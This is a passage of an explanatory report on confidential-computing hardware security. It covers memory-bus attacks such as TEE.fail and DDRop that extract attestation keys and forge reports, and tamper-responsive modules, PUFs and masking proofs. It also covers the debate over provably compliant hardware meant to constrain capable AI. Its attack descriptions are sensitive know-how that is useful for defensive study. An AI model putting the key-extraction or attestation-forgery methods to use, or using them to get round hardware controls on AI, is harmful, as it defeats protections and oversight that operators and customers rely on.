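where n is a public number and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. The chip publishes r and s as the signature, and anyone who has the message can compute h. That leaves two unknowns, k and d, in one equation. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to get d:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

This example uses n = 23, d = 7, h = 10, k = 5 and r = 3. In real ECDSA, r is computed from k by elliptic-curve arithmetic, but here it is given. The inverse of 5 mod 23 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 ≡ 1 (mod 23). The signer computes h + rd = 10 + 3 × 7 = 31 ≡ 8 (mod 23), then multiplies by 14 to get 112 ≡ 20 (mod 23), so s = 20. An attacker who sees r = 3 and s = 20 and has learned that k = 5 can compute sk − h = 20 × 5 − 10 = 90 ≡ 21 (mod 23). The inverse of r = 3 is 8, so the attacker multiplies 21 by 8 to get 168 ≡ 7 (mod 23), which is the private key d.

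The chip uses a new nonce for every signature, but it keeps the same d. One leaked nonce is therefore enough.

The nonce k leaks because of a common shortcut in computing r. The program has to multiply a point on the curve by k, and it saves time by first computing a table of the point's small multiples. It then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching table entry at each step. If it reads four bits at a time and the next four are 1011, for example, it fetches entry 11. Four bits allow only 16 entries, so an attacker has few to tell apart. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, recorded the ciphertexts that made up the table, then matched each fetched entry against them to read off k piece by piece. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

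### TEE.fail

TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues tapped one for less than $1,000, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyzer, an instrument that captures many digital signals at once.

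The cheap equipment could record only a small part of the memory traffic. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to activate SGX or TDX, which with DDR5 means 16 channels, and the interposer covered one. The team worked out which addresses used which channel, then changed the operating system so that it placed the data they wanted on the channel they were recording. They also flushed the processor's caches, the small on-chip memories that would otherwise have kept the data off the bus, and controlled the enclave's execution closely enough to match it to their recordings.

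The attack requires both full control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory slot. According to Schneier on Security, it takes three minutes. An outsider would have to break in and also hack the server, but the company that runs the server already has both kinds of access.

On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which sits near the top of the attestation chain shared by SGX and TDX. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify a second key on the same machine that signs statements about programs and virtual machines. With the extracted key, the researchers could create second keys of their own and sign any statement they liked. The victim machine had all its updates and Intel's fully trusted status, so even a customer who checked carefully would have accepted the forgeries. Intel's security announcement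 *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

The AMD result was narrower because the team extracted a program's signing keys, not AMD's own attestation keys. The keys came from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as it ran inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was written to take the same time regardless of the key, but this did not prevent the extraction. AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, have a feature that stops the operator's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the wires.

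Attackers can also steal secrets directly from an enclave, without going through attestation. The blockchain network Secret, which has a market value of $57 million, encrypts its transactions under one master key that every participating machine stores in an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues read one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key.

### Claiming GPU protection that is not there

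A forged Intel statement also undermines protection on Nvidia's GPUs. An Nvidia data center GPU can run in a confidential mode, but that mode depends on a TEE in the server's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the customer checks a TDX statement about the virtual machine together with a report signed by the GPU. If both are valid, the customer can conclude that prompts, outputs and model weights are safe from the operator on the processor, the GPU and the links between them.

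Chuang and colleagues forged a TDX statement by signing it with their own keys. They presented it alongside a genuine Nvidia report, which they had taken from a different computer and passed off as their own. Two applications that used dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software inside TDX, accepted both documents even though the work ran with no TEE protection. One of the applications was a chat interface to a language model.

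The researchers never extracted a key from an Nvidia chip. The GPU's report accurately described the GPU that signed it, but only the TDX statement was supposed to tie that GPU to the customer's virtual machine. A customer deceived in this way would send model weights to a server whose operator could copy them. The same trick would mislead anyone who used attestation to check what a chip's owner was doing with it.

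The GPU's own memory is harder to tap. In Nvidia's H100, the memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. This matters because the H100 does not encrypt this memory or the links between H100s (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). The H100's successor, the B100, encrypts both.

### Are physical attacks the vendors' problem?

AMD considers physical attacks out of scope and planned no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel kept to the same position. Both companies had published this exclusion years earlier, so customers who read the documents could have known that physical attacks weren't covered.

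Many customers nevertheless buy the feature to protect themselves from the operator. Chuang and colleagues cite blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server in any location, as long as it presents valid attestation. One such system, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month, and the team showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. The operator in these networks is a stranger with physical access to the server and a financial motive to attack it, so the vendors' assumption that someone trustworthy guards the server does not hold.

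Large clouds are a harder case because their servers stand in guarded buildings, and a cloud company that planted interposers would risk its whole business. But a single technician might plant one, or a court or government might compel the company to cooperate. Ordinary users may also depend on the security of TEEs. Meta's Private Processing, for instance, uses attested TEEs for WhatsApp. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) dispute that such hardware resolves the conflict between AI and encrypted messaging.

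The vendors are right about what they promised in their technical papers, but memory encryption loses much of its purpose if it isn't designed to withstand attacks on the memory bus. It still protects against other customers, hackers who remotely take over the operator's software, and someone who only steals the memory modules.

### What better encryption would fix, and its cost

The dictionary attack fails if the ciphertext changes with every write. One way to do this is to give each block of memory a version number that goes up by one with each write. The processor encrypts the address and version number together to make a string of random-looking bits, then combines that string with the data. In the toy example, "yes" (0110) at address A might be combined with 1010 the first time and 0111 the second. The ciphertexts would then be 1100 and 0001, and an observer would learn nothing from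 comparing them.

Even if the ciphertext changes, the processor also needs a message authentication code (MAC) to detect when an attacker alters memory. A MAC is a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026), which concerns chips for neural networks, describes combining MACs with version numbers. If the processor computes the tag over the data, the address and the version number, altered data no longer matches its tag.

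An attacker can still restore an old block together with its old tag and old version number, and all three will match. To guarantee freshness, meaning that memory holds the latest value written, the processor must keep the version numbers where the attacker cannot roll them back. This is difficult because a terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks. 8-byte version numbers for all of them would fill more than 100 gigabytes, far more than fits on a processor.

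The usual solution is a tree. Version numbers stay in ordinary memory, a second layer of numbers protects groups of them, a third layer protects the second, and so on up to a single number stored on the chip. With groups of eight, 512 megabytes of protected memory needs 8 layers and a terabyte needs 12. A single read can require an extra memory access for each layer, though caches avoid many of these.

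Intel's consumer processors once had a version of SGX that resisted this class of attack, using an encryption tweak that changed with every write. Intel gave up that protection when it moved SGX to servers, where customers wanted up to 1 terabyte of protected memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has since discontinued the consumer version, partly because of its performance. In their slides on BadRAM, De Meulemeester and colleagues say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned strong cryptography for memory. The only other solution they name is to build the memory into the processor package, which would work in principle but limits the memory's size and flexibility.

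Owners of existing servers cannot get the fix as an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that changing the microcode, the low-level code a chipmaker can update after sale, could not alter the memory encryption engine.

### DDRop and the other attacks of 2026

Until September 2026, attackers could only eavesdrop on DDR5 memory, not tamper with it. Its new command format blocks the address manipulation used in Battering RAM, and TEE.fail's interposer was bulky and slowed the bus, which made it easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed these limits with a small board of switches that costs $159 in parts, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After installing it, the attacker can do everything else in software, without another visit. The team, which included a Google researcher, released the designs and code (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack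 Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

DDRop blocks writes to memory. When the processor sends a write command, the interposer corrupts it so that the memory module detects an error and discards it. The module sends an error signal, but the interposer has cut the wire that carries it. The old value stays in memory, and the processor later reads and decrypts it without error, because these TEEs do not guarantee that a read returns the latest value written.

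To break TDX, the team used this against page tables, the lists that determine which parts of physical memory a virtual machine may use. Trusted firmware normally clears each new table before use. The attackers first put their own data in that memory, then dropped the writes that should have cleared it, so the firmware treated their data as a valid table. A virtual machine they controlled could then access any memory address in the server.

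They then corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine until it switched into debug mode, which had a 50% chance of happening at each attempt. Debug mode let them copy the machine's memory in readable form. They then restored the original settings so that the victim noticed nothing. In a second demonstration, they started a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrote the record of what it had booted. Intel's firmware then produced a valid attestation report for the wrong software. Intel could not stop this by revoking a key, because no key had been stolen.

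TDX's optional mode with cryptographic integrity checks blocked the debug trick, but the forged report still worked because the attackers were rewriting data under their own virtual machine's key. This confirms the earlier point about freshness, that checking that data is authentic does not show that it is current.

An attacker may not need to visit the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. *Mior* (2026) describes another, in which a malicious operator misdirects traffic inside an AMD processor while it sets up SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP's memory protections then never start, so the operator can read virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work by Muhammad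 Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer can check a genuine machine and still send data to a different one. Seven ways of tying the check to the customer's connection all failed to prevent this.

Vendors can often fix software and protocols, but countering the interposer attacks requires new hardware. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD is adding protection to the back of the chip, apparently in its programmable Versal line. This protection is meant to counter laser attacks, which go through the back of the chip, and an interposer on the memory bus would not disturb it.

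Users of TEEs have begun to ask where a machine is. Some blockchain networks now require evidence that a server is in a known cloud data center, the approach described in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Others accept only a list of individual processors that someone has vouched for. Intel's guidance also points to a way for owners to show which machines are theirs. A customer who relies on such evidence has accepted the vendors' condition and must trust whoever controls access to the building.

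## Can hardware be built to resist tampering?

Bank cards, pay-TV decoders and electricity meters are used in places their makers can't guard, so the makers have to build protection into them. A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, like a safe or a chip buried in epoxy resin. A tamper-evident device may let an attacker in, but the attack leaves traces an inspector can find, such as a broken seal. A tamper-responsive device detects an attack while it is happening and reacts, usually by erasing its secret keys, which is called zeroization.

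Traces of tampering help only if someone inspects the device in time to cancel a stolen key. A tamper-responsive device can protect its keys without an inspection, but its sensors need constant power, even in storage.

People were protecting codes and keys from capture before electronics existed. According to *Tamper Resistance*, navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could sink them, and Russian spies and diplomats had keys printed on cellulose nitrate paper, which burned furiously. These methods only worked if someone had time to act, so enemies often captured keys in surprise attacks. Designers therefore built cipher machines that lost their settings when anyone opened the case.

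### The bank security module

A bank's computers must check the PINs customers type into cash machines, but the bank doesn't want its own programmers, or another bank's, to read them. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla had the idea of doing this work in a separate sealed computer, now called a hardware security module. *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (Anderson, 2001) describes typical modules as "basically PCs in steel cases with lid switches". The power for the key memory ran through the switches, so lifting the lid erased the keys.

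An attacker could get around the switches by cutting through the case, so makers added photocells, which detect light, and tilt switches. A maintenance engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better modules had their batteries on the outside and kept everything secret in a core that nobody needed to open.

Makers set this core in hard, opaque epoxy so that anyone cutting into it would at least leave marks. But someone left alone with the module for a short time could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and probe one of the chips. The scraping should in theory damage the components, but Anderson says that removing the epoxy is in practice "just a matter of patience".

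In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS module used a sensor buried in epoxy, made of nichrome wire about as thick as a human hair and wound loosely around the electronics. A drill or laser would break the wire, causing the keys to be erased. But an attacker can slowly sandblast the epoxy until the intact wires are exposed, then connect a bypass around them. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a chip protected by wires in epoxy while the chip was still running on its battery.

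IBM's next module, the 4753, replaced the loose wire with a membrane printed with lines of conductive ink. Its successor, the 4758, used a urethane membrane with four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM embedded this membrane in a chemically similar substance, so an attacker cutting inward would struggle to find the conductors, let alone connect to them.

A mesh protects the keys only if erasing them works, and memory can keep traces of what it held. One security module had used the same master keys for some years, and their values had burned into its static RAM, the kind of memory that holds data as long as it has power. When the module started up, about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. Cold can also preserve data in static RAM, as it does in DRAM during a cold boot attack. Without power, the data can last several seconds below about −20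 °C and minutes in liquid nitrogen. Engineers knew by the 1980s that this could give an attacker time to cut through the mesh and remove the chips. Radiation can also burn data into memory. The better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms.

The 4758 also had solid aluminum shielding and a filter on its power supply, which blocked signals that might leak a key. IBM put the shielding inside the mesh because an attacker could otherwise have cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna.

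### The module that leaked through its commands

The 4758 was the leading commercial security module of the early 2000s. Anderson and his students tried hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005, but they never found a way through the hardware. According to Anderson, an attacker who penetrated the membrane would be left with a useless device.

The bank's main computer sends commands to the 4758 module, such as "check this PIN" or "re-encrypt this PIN for another bank", and IBM's standard banking software offered more than 100 of them. Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. Many of the flaws came from older products that the 4758 had to stay compatible with.

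A security module that Anderson designed computes a "natural" PIN by encrypting the customer's account number with a secret key. If the customer's real PIN is different, the bank stores the difference. In Anderson's example, the natural PIN is 0224 and the stored difference is 6565, and adding them digit by digit gives the customer's PIN, 6789.

One bank was moving its customers to longer account numbers and wanted them to keep their PINs. It asked for a command that would take an old account number, a new one and a PIN, and return the difference between the old PIN and the new one. Anderson supplied it with a warning to remove it once the job was done, but the bank left it in place. About a year and a half later, a programmer realized that he could enter his own account number and PIN together with the managing director's account number. The module would then return the amount to subtract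 from his own PIN to get the director's. If his PIN was 6789 and the module returned 4321, the director's was 2468. (He told his boss.)

No sensor could have detected this, because nobody had tampered with anything. Other makers' modules have had similar problems. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto module that let them install their own software and download all the module's secrets. Anderson reports that many banks now buy expensive security modules to satisfy auditors, then rely on other access controls to protect the modules from attack.

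### Certificates and classes of attacker

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest physical level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The levels, in outline, require the following physical protection:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
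| 3 | A strong case or hard potting, with keys erased when a cover opens |
| 4 | A sensing envelope that detects penetration from any side and erases the keys, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is much bigger than the others because IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the government adopted only the first three and the sixth. Experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack, according to *Tamper Resistance*, and many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5". Critics complained that the standard left out attacks through a module's commands, which is how the 4758 could hold the top certificate and still leak keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and takes most of its content from international standards.

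A security level is hard to interpret without knowing who might attack. When IBM launched the 4753 in 1991, it sorted attackers into three classes. Class 1, "clever outsiders", are intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialist training and access to most of the system. Class 3, "funded organizations", can assemble teams of specialists with the best tools, and may recruit people from class 2. IBM intended the early 4753 to stop class 2 attackers and the 4758 to stop class 3.

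These attacker classes are less useful now because clever outsiders can rent the same equipment that funded organizations use. The ENISA scheme scores time, tools, skill and samples separately, so it better describes an attacker such as a student who has almost no money but can book an afternoon on a focused ion beam.

### The price of a sensitive alarm

If a module erases its keys too readily, its owner can lose them without any attack. Temperature alarms cause the most trouble. Static RAM begins to retain its contents after power is cut at about −20 °C, but an alarm set at that temperature would also erase the keys of a module shipped in an aircraft hold at −40 °C. Lowering the alarm to −50 °C would prevent this, but an attacker could then chill the module to −45 °C without triggering it. No temperature threshold can separate shipping from an attack, because the module can be equally cold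 in both cases.

Vibration, power surges and radio interference also cause false alarms, and even rare ones add up across many modules. If a company has 10,000 modules and each gives one false alarm a century, it will lose 100 sets of keys a year. It could make the sensors less sensitive, but attackers could then do more without setting them off.

The right threshold may also change without anyone noticing. Memory chips vary in how long they hold data after losing power, and their makers have no reason to control this. A module that passes a test with one make of chip can fail it with chips of the same make bought a year later.

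### Keys that come from flaws in the chip

Another approach is to leave no stored key for the attacker to find. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random differences between chips made from the same design. In static RAM, each cell consists of two opposing circuits, and the slightly stronger one determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Most cells settle the same way every time, but the pattern differs from chip to chip. A chip can compute a key from this pattern whenever it needs one, using stored error-correction data to correct for the few cells that vary. When the power is off, the key is not held as trapped charge that an electron microscope could read.

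Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, distinguishes "weak" PUFs like this one, which give only one or a few outputs, from "strong" PUFs, which respond to many different inputs. With a strong PUF, the owner can record some inputs and their outputs before shipping the chip. Later, the owner sends one of those inputs, and only the genuine chip should return the matching output.

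Machine learning has undermined many of the strong designs. In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through, say, 64 stages. Each bit of the input decides whether the signals run straight through a stage or swap paths, and the output bit records which signal wins. The winning margin is

Δ = w₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆₄φ₆₄

where each φ is +1 or −1 and anyone can work it out from the input. The w's are combinations of delays particular to that chip. The output is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number of possible inputs is 2^64, far too many to record, but the chip's behavior depends on only 65 unknown numbers. An attacker who has seen a few thousand inputs and outputs can estimate them with a standard learning algorithm and then predict the rest. Designers have made the formula more complicated, but Knechtel writes that most electronic PUFs have limited randomness and may be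 open to this kind of cloning. Optical PUFs, which use light scattered by randomly placed particles, behave more chaotically.

A weak PUF produces too few outputs for an attacker to learn from, but its key still has to appear in the chip's memory during use, where a laser may be able to read it. Start-up values are also not perfectly stable, because memory that holds one value for years can come to favor it. The same effect burned the keys into the old bank module's memory. A PUF can therefore keep a key out of a chip that is switched off, but it gives little protection while the chip is running.

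### Splitting a secret into shares

Designers repaired the bank module to resist known attacks. The 4758's record is good evidence that it was hard to break, but a capable team that failed to break it may have missed an attack. In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner set out to prove that a circuit keeps its secret from anyone who can read a limited number of its wires.

The attacker in this model can read any t wires during each clock cycle, the basic time step of a chip. This limit is reasonable for someone probing a chip with needles, because a probing station with five needles costs considerably more than a station with one. The designer also has to predict only how much information will leak, not how it will leak.

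The defense, which engineers call masking, splits every secret bit into random shares. Against one needle, two shares are enough. To store a secret bit x, the circuit picks a random bit x₁ and computes x₂ = x ⊕ x₁ (⊕ again gives 1 where bits differ). There are four equally simple cases:

| Secret x | Share x₁ (random) | Share x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

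The needle reads 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whichever share it touches and whatever the secret is, so the attacker learns no more than they would by tossing a coin. The paper similarly defines a circuit as private if a program with no access to its insides could produce readings with the same statistics as the real ones.

An attacker with two needles can defeat this version by reading both x₁ and x₂, since x₁ ⊕ x₂ is the secret. The circuit needs at least t + 1 shares to resist t needles. It also needs to keep changing the shares, or an attacker with one needle could read x₁ in one clock cycle and x₂ in the next.

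Computing on the shares without ever bringing them together is harder. To flip a secret bit, the circuit just flips one share. But suppose it needs a AND b, which is 1 only if both secret bits are 1. In terms of shares,

ab = (a₁ ⊕ a₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

and the circuit has to divide these four products between two output shares. If it made the first share a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂, that would equal a₁b. This is always 0 when b is 0 but is 1 half the time when b is 1, so a single needle there would learn something about b. The circuit avoids this by adding a fresh random bit r:

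c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ r

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((r ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁)

For example, let a and b both be 1, with shares a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and let r = 1. Then c₁ = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and c₂ = 0 ⊕ ((1 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 1) = 0. Together they give 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, which is correct. The order of the brackets matters because if the circuit combined a₁b₂ with a₂b₁ before adding r, that intermediate result would always be 0 when both secrets were 0, and the needle would again reveal something about them.

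With k shares per bit, each AND gate needs k² products, so two shares need four products and nine shares need 81. Nine is the minimum that resists eight probes. To resist t probes, Ishai and colleagues used 2t + 1 shares in their basic proof and noted that a small change reduces this to t + 1. Either way, the circuit's size grows roughly with t², which is practical for a cipher of a few thousand gates if t is small. Some methods have overhead that grows more slowly. Coron and Spignoli describe one in *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* whose running time is proportional to t, but for AES it beats ordinary masking only from about 6,000 probes upward.

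Masking also works against power analysis. Because the measurements are noisy, the number of recordings the attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares each secret value is split into. Smartcard makers have used masking in bank cards for many years.

### Where the proof stops

In this model, each wire carries one value per clock cycle. In a real circuit, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so the gate's output can flicker before it settles, which engineers call a glitch. If r arrives late in the example above, a wire can briefly carry the unsafe combination of a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) describes an extended model that accounts for glitches, in which a probe on a wire reveals everything feeding into that wire, back to the last register (a small store that holds its value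 for a whole cycle).

Designers can deal with glitches by proving security in the stricter model, but attackers can completely break the assumption that the number of probes is limited. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) showed how to read all of a chip's registers at once. The most advanced probing station on the market that year had at most eight needles, so a designer might have felt safe with nine shares.

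Researchers varied a chip's supply voltage at a known frequency while scanning a laser across its back. Only transistors that were switched on changed the reflected light at that frequency, so one scan showed the state of every register at a chosen moment. Earlier optical attacks had to average measurements from many repetitions of a computation, which masking prevented by splitting the secret into different random shares each time, but this attack needed only one measurement.

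The team extracted complete AES keys from masked circuits on a programmable chip made with a 60-nanometer process. When they knew where the key registers were, they read the shares from the image and combined them. In that case, the amount an attacker has to read grows only in proportion to the number of shares. When they did not know, they took snapshots in several consecutive clock cycles and used a program to search for a key consistent with all of them. The attack works only if the attacker can stop the clock at the right moment or the chip has left the shares in its registers.

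The masking proofs are still correct for an attacker with t probes. Ishai and colleagues also pointed out that no general method can protect every circuit from someone who sees all its wires. But a chip's buyer wants protection from any attacker, and Knechtel warns that a formal guarantee no longer holds when its assumptions about the attacker are out of date.

A later proof covers zeroization and has a similar weak point. In *Private Circuits II*, Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2006) considered an attacker who can force wires to 0 or 1 or flip them, including the wires of the alarm itself. An ordinary alarm would fail because it ends in a wire that signals "correct" or "incorrect", and the attacker can force that wire to "correct". Their design spreads the checking and erasing through the whole circuit and encodes the signals randomly, so that interference anywhere is very likely to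 wipe the memory. The proof holds even if the attacker eventually alters every wire, but only if the number altered in each clock cycle stays within a limit.

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot add wires, but a focused ion beam can add them. An attacker who can add wires could connect the memory to the output and read the key, and according to the paper, no general defense against such an attacker could exist.

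### Could a proof cover the physics?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provably compliant hardware", whose guarantees would hold even against an AI more capable than any human attacker. Such a device would act only after checking that the action satisfied a set of formal rules. A GPU, for example, would run only programs that came with a mathematical proof that they met its safety specification. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, so a small trusted checker could safely accept proofs from an untrusted AI.

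All of this works only if an attacker cannot alter the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose formal models of tamper detection, and would like proofs that a device detects "every physically possible attack". The device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, with a precise contract stating when to warn other devices and when to erase its keys. They present this as a research problem, with open questions that include how to prove that sensors report accurately and how to bound the error in a mathematical model of a physical object. They also accept that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and that saboteurs could exploit self-destruction.

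They insist on proof because computers have a finite number of states. If no proof exists that such a system is safe, they argue, then some sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence. This is sound for a mathematical model, but critics object that an attacker works on the actual device, which may differ from the model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, makes this point about AI safety proofs in general. It argues that a proof relative to a model of the world has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough.

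Omohundro answers that the formal model should include the physics as well. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, argued that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. In the discussion of the essay, Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws are already known for everything in ordinary experience. They hold up to energies of about 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10. Engineers also have formal models of circuits and materials based on those laws. Designers don't have to verify every possible device, because they can choose designs that are easy to verify.

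Rowhammer supports this view. Chipmakers use formal methods to check their digital logic, but a purely logical model of memory cannot represent the electrical disturbance between neighboring rows that Rowhammer exploits. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro suggests that a model including the chip's electromagnetism and materials could be used to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access.

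Other participants in the 2024 discussion doubted that the models fit together. One argued that engineers use different approximations for optical fibers, fluids and semiconductors, and choose them by experiment. He said someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Another replied that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and can calculate more exactly when it matters. That is a reasonable answer for a bridge or a power supply, but an attacker will try to make the neglected effects matter. Omohundro concedes that an adversary may be able to exploit a deeper level of physics than the model describes, and says that models must therefore include the ways their assumptions can fail.

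The laws of physics are also not enough to determine the state of a particular chip. PUFs work because chips made from one design differ in ways their makers cannot control. Omohundro would handle this uncertainty by proving bounds that contain every possible behavior. This could work for ordinary manufacturing variation, but the bounds would also have to hold while someone thinned, froze or irradiated the chip. If they are too wide, the designer cannot use them to prove anything useful.

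Goldhaber and Omohundro acknowledge that a security claim must specify the attacker. In Omohundro's words, it "will always be relative to a specified class of attackers". These classes can range from someone with one probing needle to anyone who obeys the laws of physics. There are security proofs for masking against attackers near the weaker end of this range, but nobody has published a comparable proof for a real device against attackers near the stronger end. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) takes a more modest position that fits the record better. It treats proofs as one layer of defense among several, because they can remove mistakes in how a program implements its specification but leave side channels open.

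### Progress since 2025

Recent advances have mostly been in checking proofs about circuits. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) cites several flawed handwritten proofs of masking security as a reason to automate the work. *aLEAKator* (2025) describes verification of both masked hardware and the software running on it, with models that can include glitches. *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for hardware that runs post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The proofs assume an attacker with one probe per clock cycle and do not cover glitches. All three papers use models with a limited number of probes, so they do not address the laser snapshot.

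Software verification has moved faster. In a November 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Goldhaber and Omohundro had predicted in 2024 that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, and it now outperforms them. A shortage of mathematicians is therefore no longer the main obstacle to provable hardware, but someone still has to model a device accurately, build it and let people attack it. The British research agency ARIA lists hardware security as a possible application in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*.

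Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested starting with a mechanical lock proven impossible to pick. A lock has far fewer parts than a chip and no power supply to measure. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that the approach is practical, bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would fail. The other side can win only if it produces a formally verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock then survives a year of attempts by experts. The person who took the bet later put the chance of success below 10%, because after six months no relevant physical project had started.

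## What do fences, guards and locks do for a data center?

Fences, guards and locks protect a data center's chips by keeping outsiders from getting enough time alone with them to attack them. They don't make the chips themselves more resistant. Laboratory attacks take hours or weeks with the chip, and even a three-minute attack on the memory bus requires someone to reach the server and open it.

Most of the engineering behind this kind of protection comes from nuclear sites, which also have a small, valuable target inside a large building. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) describes the methods used by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. Sandia had more than 30 years of experience in the field by then.

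### Detection, delay and response

In Whitehead and colleagues' scheme, a protection system has to provide detection, delay and response. Detection is finding out that an intruder is there, and delay is slowing the intruder down. Response is getting enough guards to the right place to stop the intruder, and winning if there is a fight.

Detecting an intruder takes a person as well as a sensor, because weather and animals also set sensors off. An operator has to look at the camera image and decide whether the alarm is real. If the operator dismisses a real alarm, engineers count the intrusion as undetected.

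To reduce false alarms, which waste the operator's time, designers can have the alarm sound only when two different sensors, such as a ground vibration sensor and an electric field sensor, trigger at about the same time. If each sensor gives one false alarm an hour, at random, and the system requires both within the same minute, false alarms fall to one every 60 hours. But the system also misses more intruders, because an intruder now has to set off both sensors. If each detects 90% of intruders, independently of the other, the pair detects only 81%. The makers of tamper-responsive modules face the same trade-off when they set a temperature alarm.

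Barriers delay intruders, but the delay helps only after the intruder is detected. A wall that takes ten minutes to cut through gives the guards ten minutes to respond if an alarm goes off when the cutting starts, but no extra time if the only sensor is in the room behind the wall.

A site that looks well protected may also deter attackers. Whitehead and colleagues leave deterrence out of their calculations because nobody can measure it, and they warn against assuming that a site has deterred attacks just because none have happened.

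### From the fence to the rack

The table lists the barriers in the order an intruder moving inward would reach them. Most of the delays come from *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military building criteria. The figure for the gate comes from a worked example by Snell (2014), a Sandia engineer.

| Layer | What can reveal an intruder | Example delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Fence sensors, cameras | 8–10 seconds |
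| Gate | Guards, cameras | 45 seconds |
| Open ground | Cameras, ground sensors | 1 second per 10 feet |
| Building door, window or wall | Door contacts, glass-breakage sensors | 1–2 minutes |
| Entry lock | Badge and identity checks, tailgating sensors | Depends on its two doors |
| Hardened door to the data hall | Door contacts | 2–4 minutes |
| Cage and rack | Door contacts, motion sensors in the hall | Depends on construction |
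| Work at the target | Motion sensors | 3 minutes |

A fence mainly marks a line that people don't cross by accident, so an alarm there probably means someone crossed it deliberately. It does little to slow an intruder down. The open ground behind it gives cameras a clear view. The gate is harder to secure than the fence because it must let employees and deliveries through, and it also needs barriers that can stop a vehicle.

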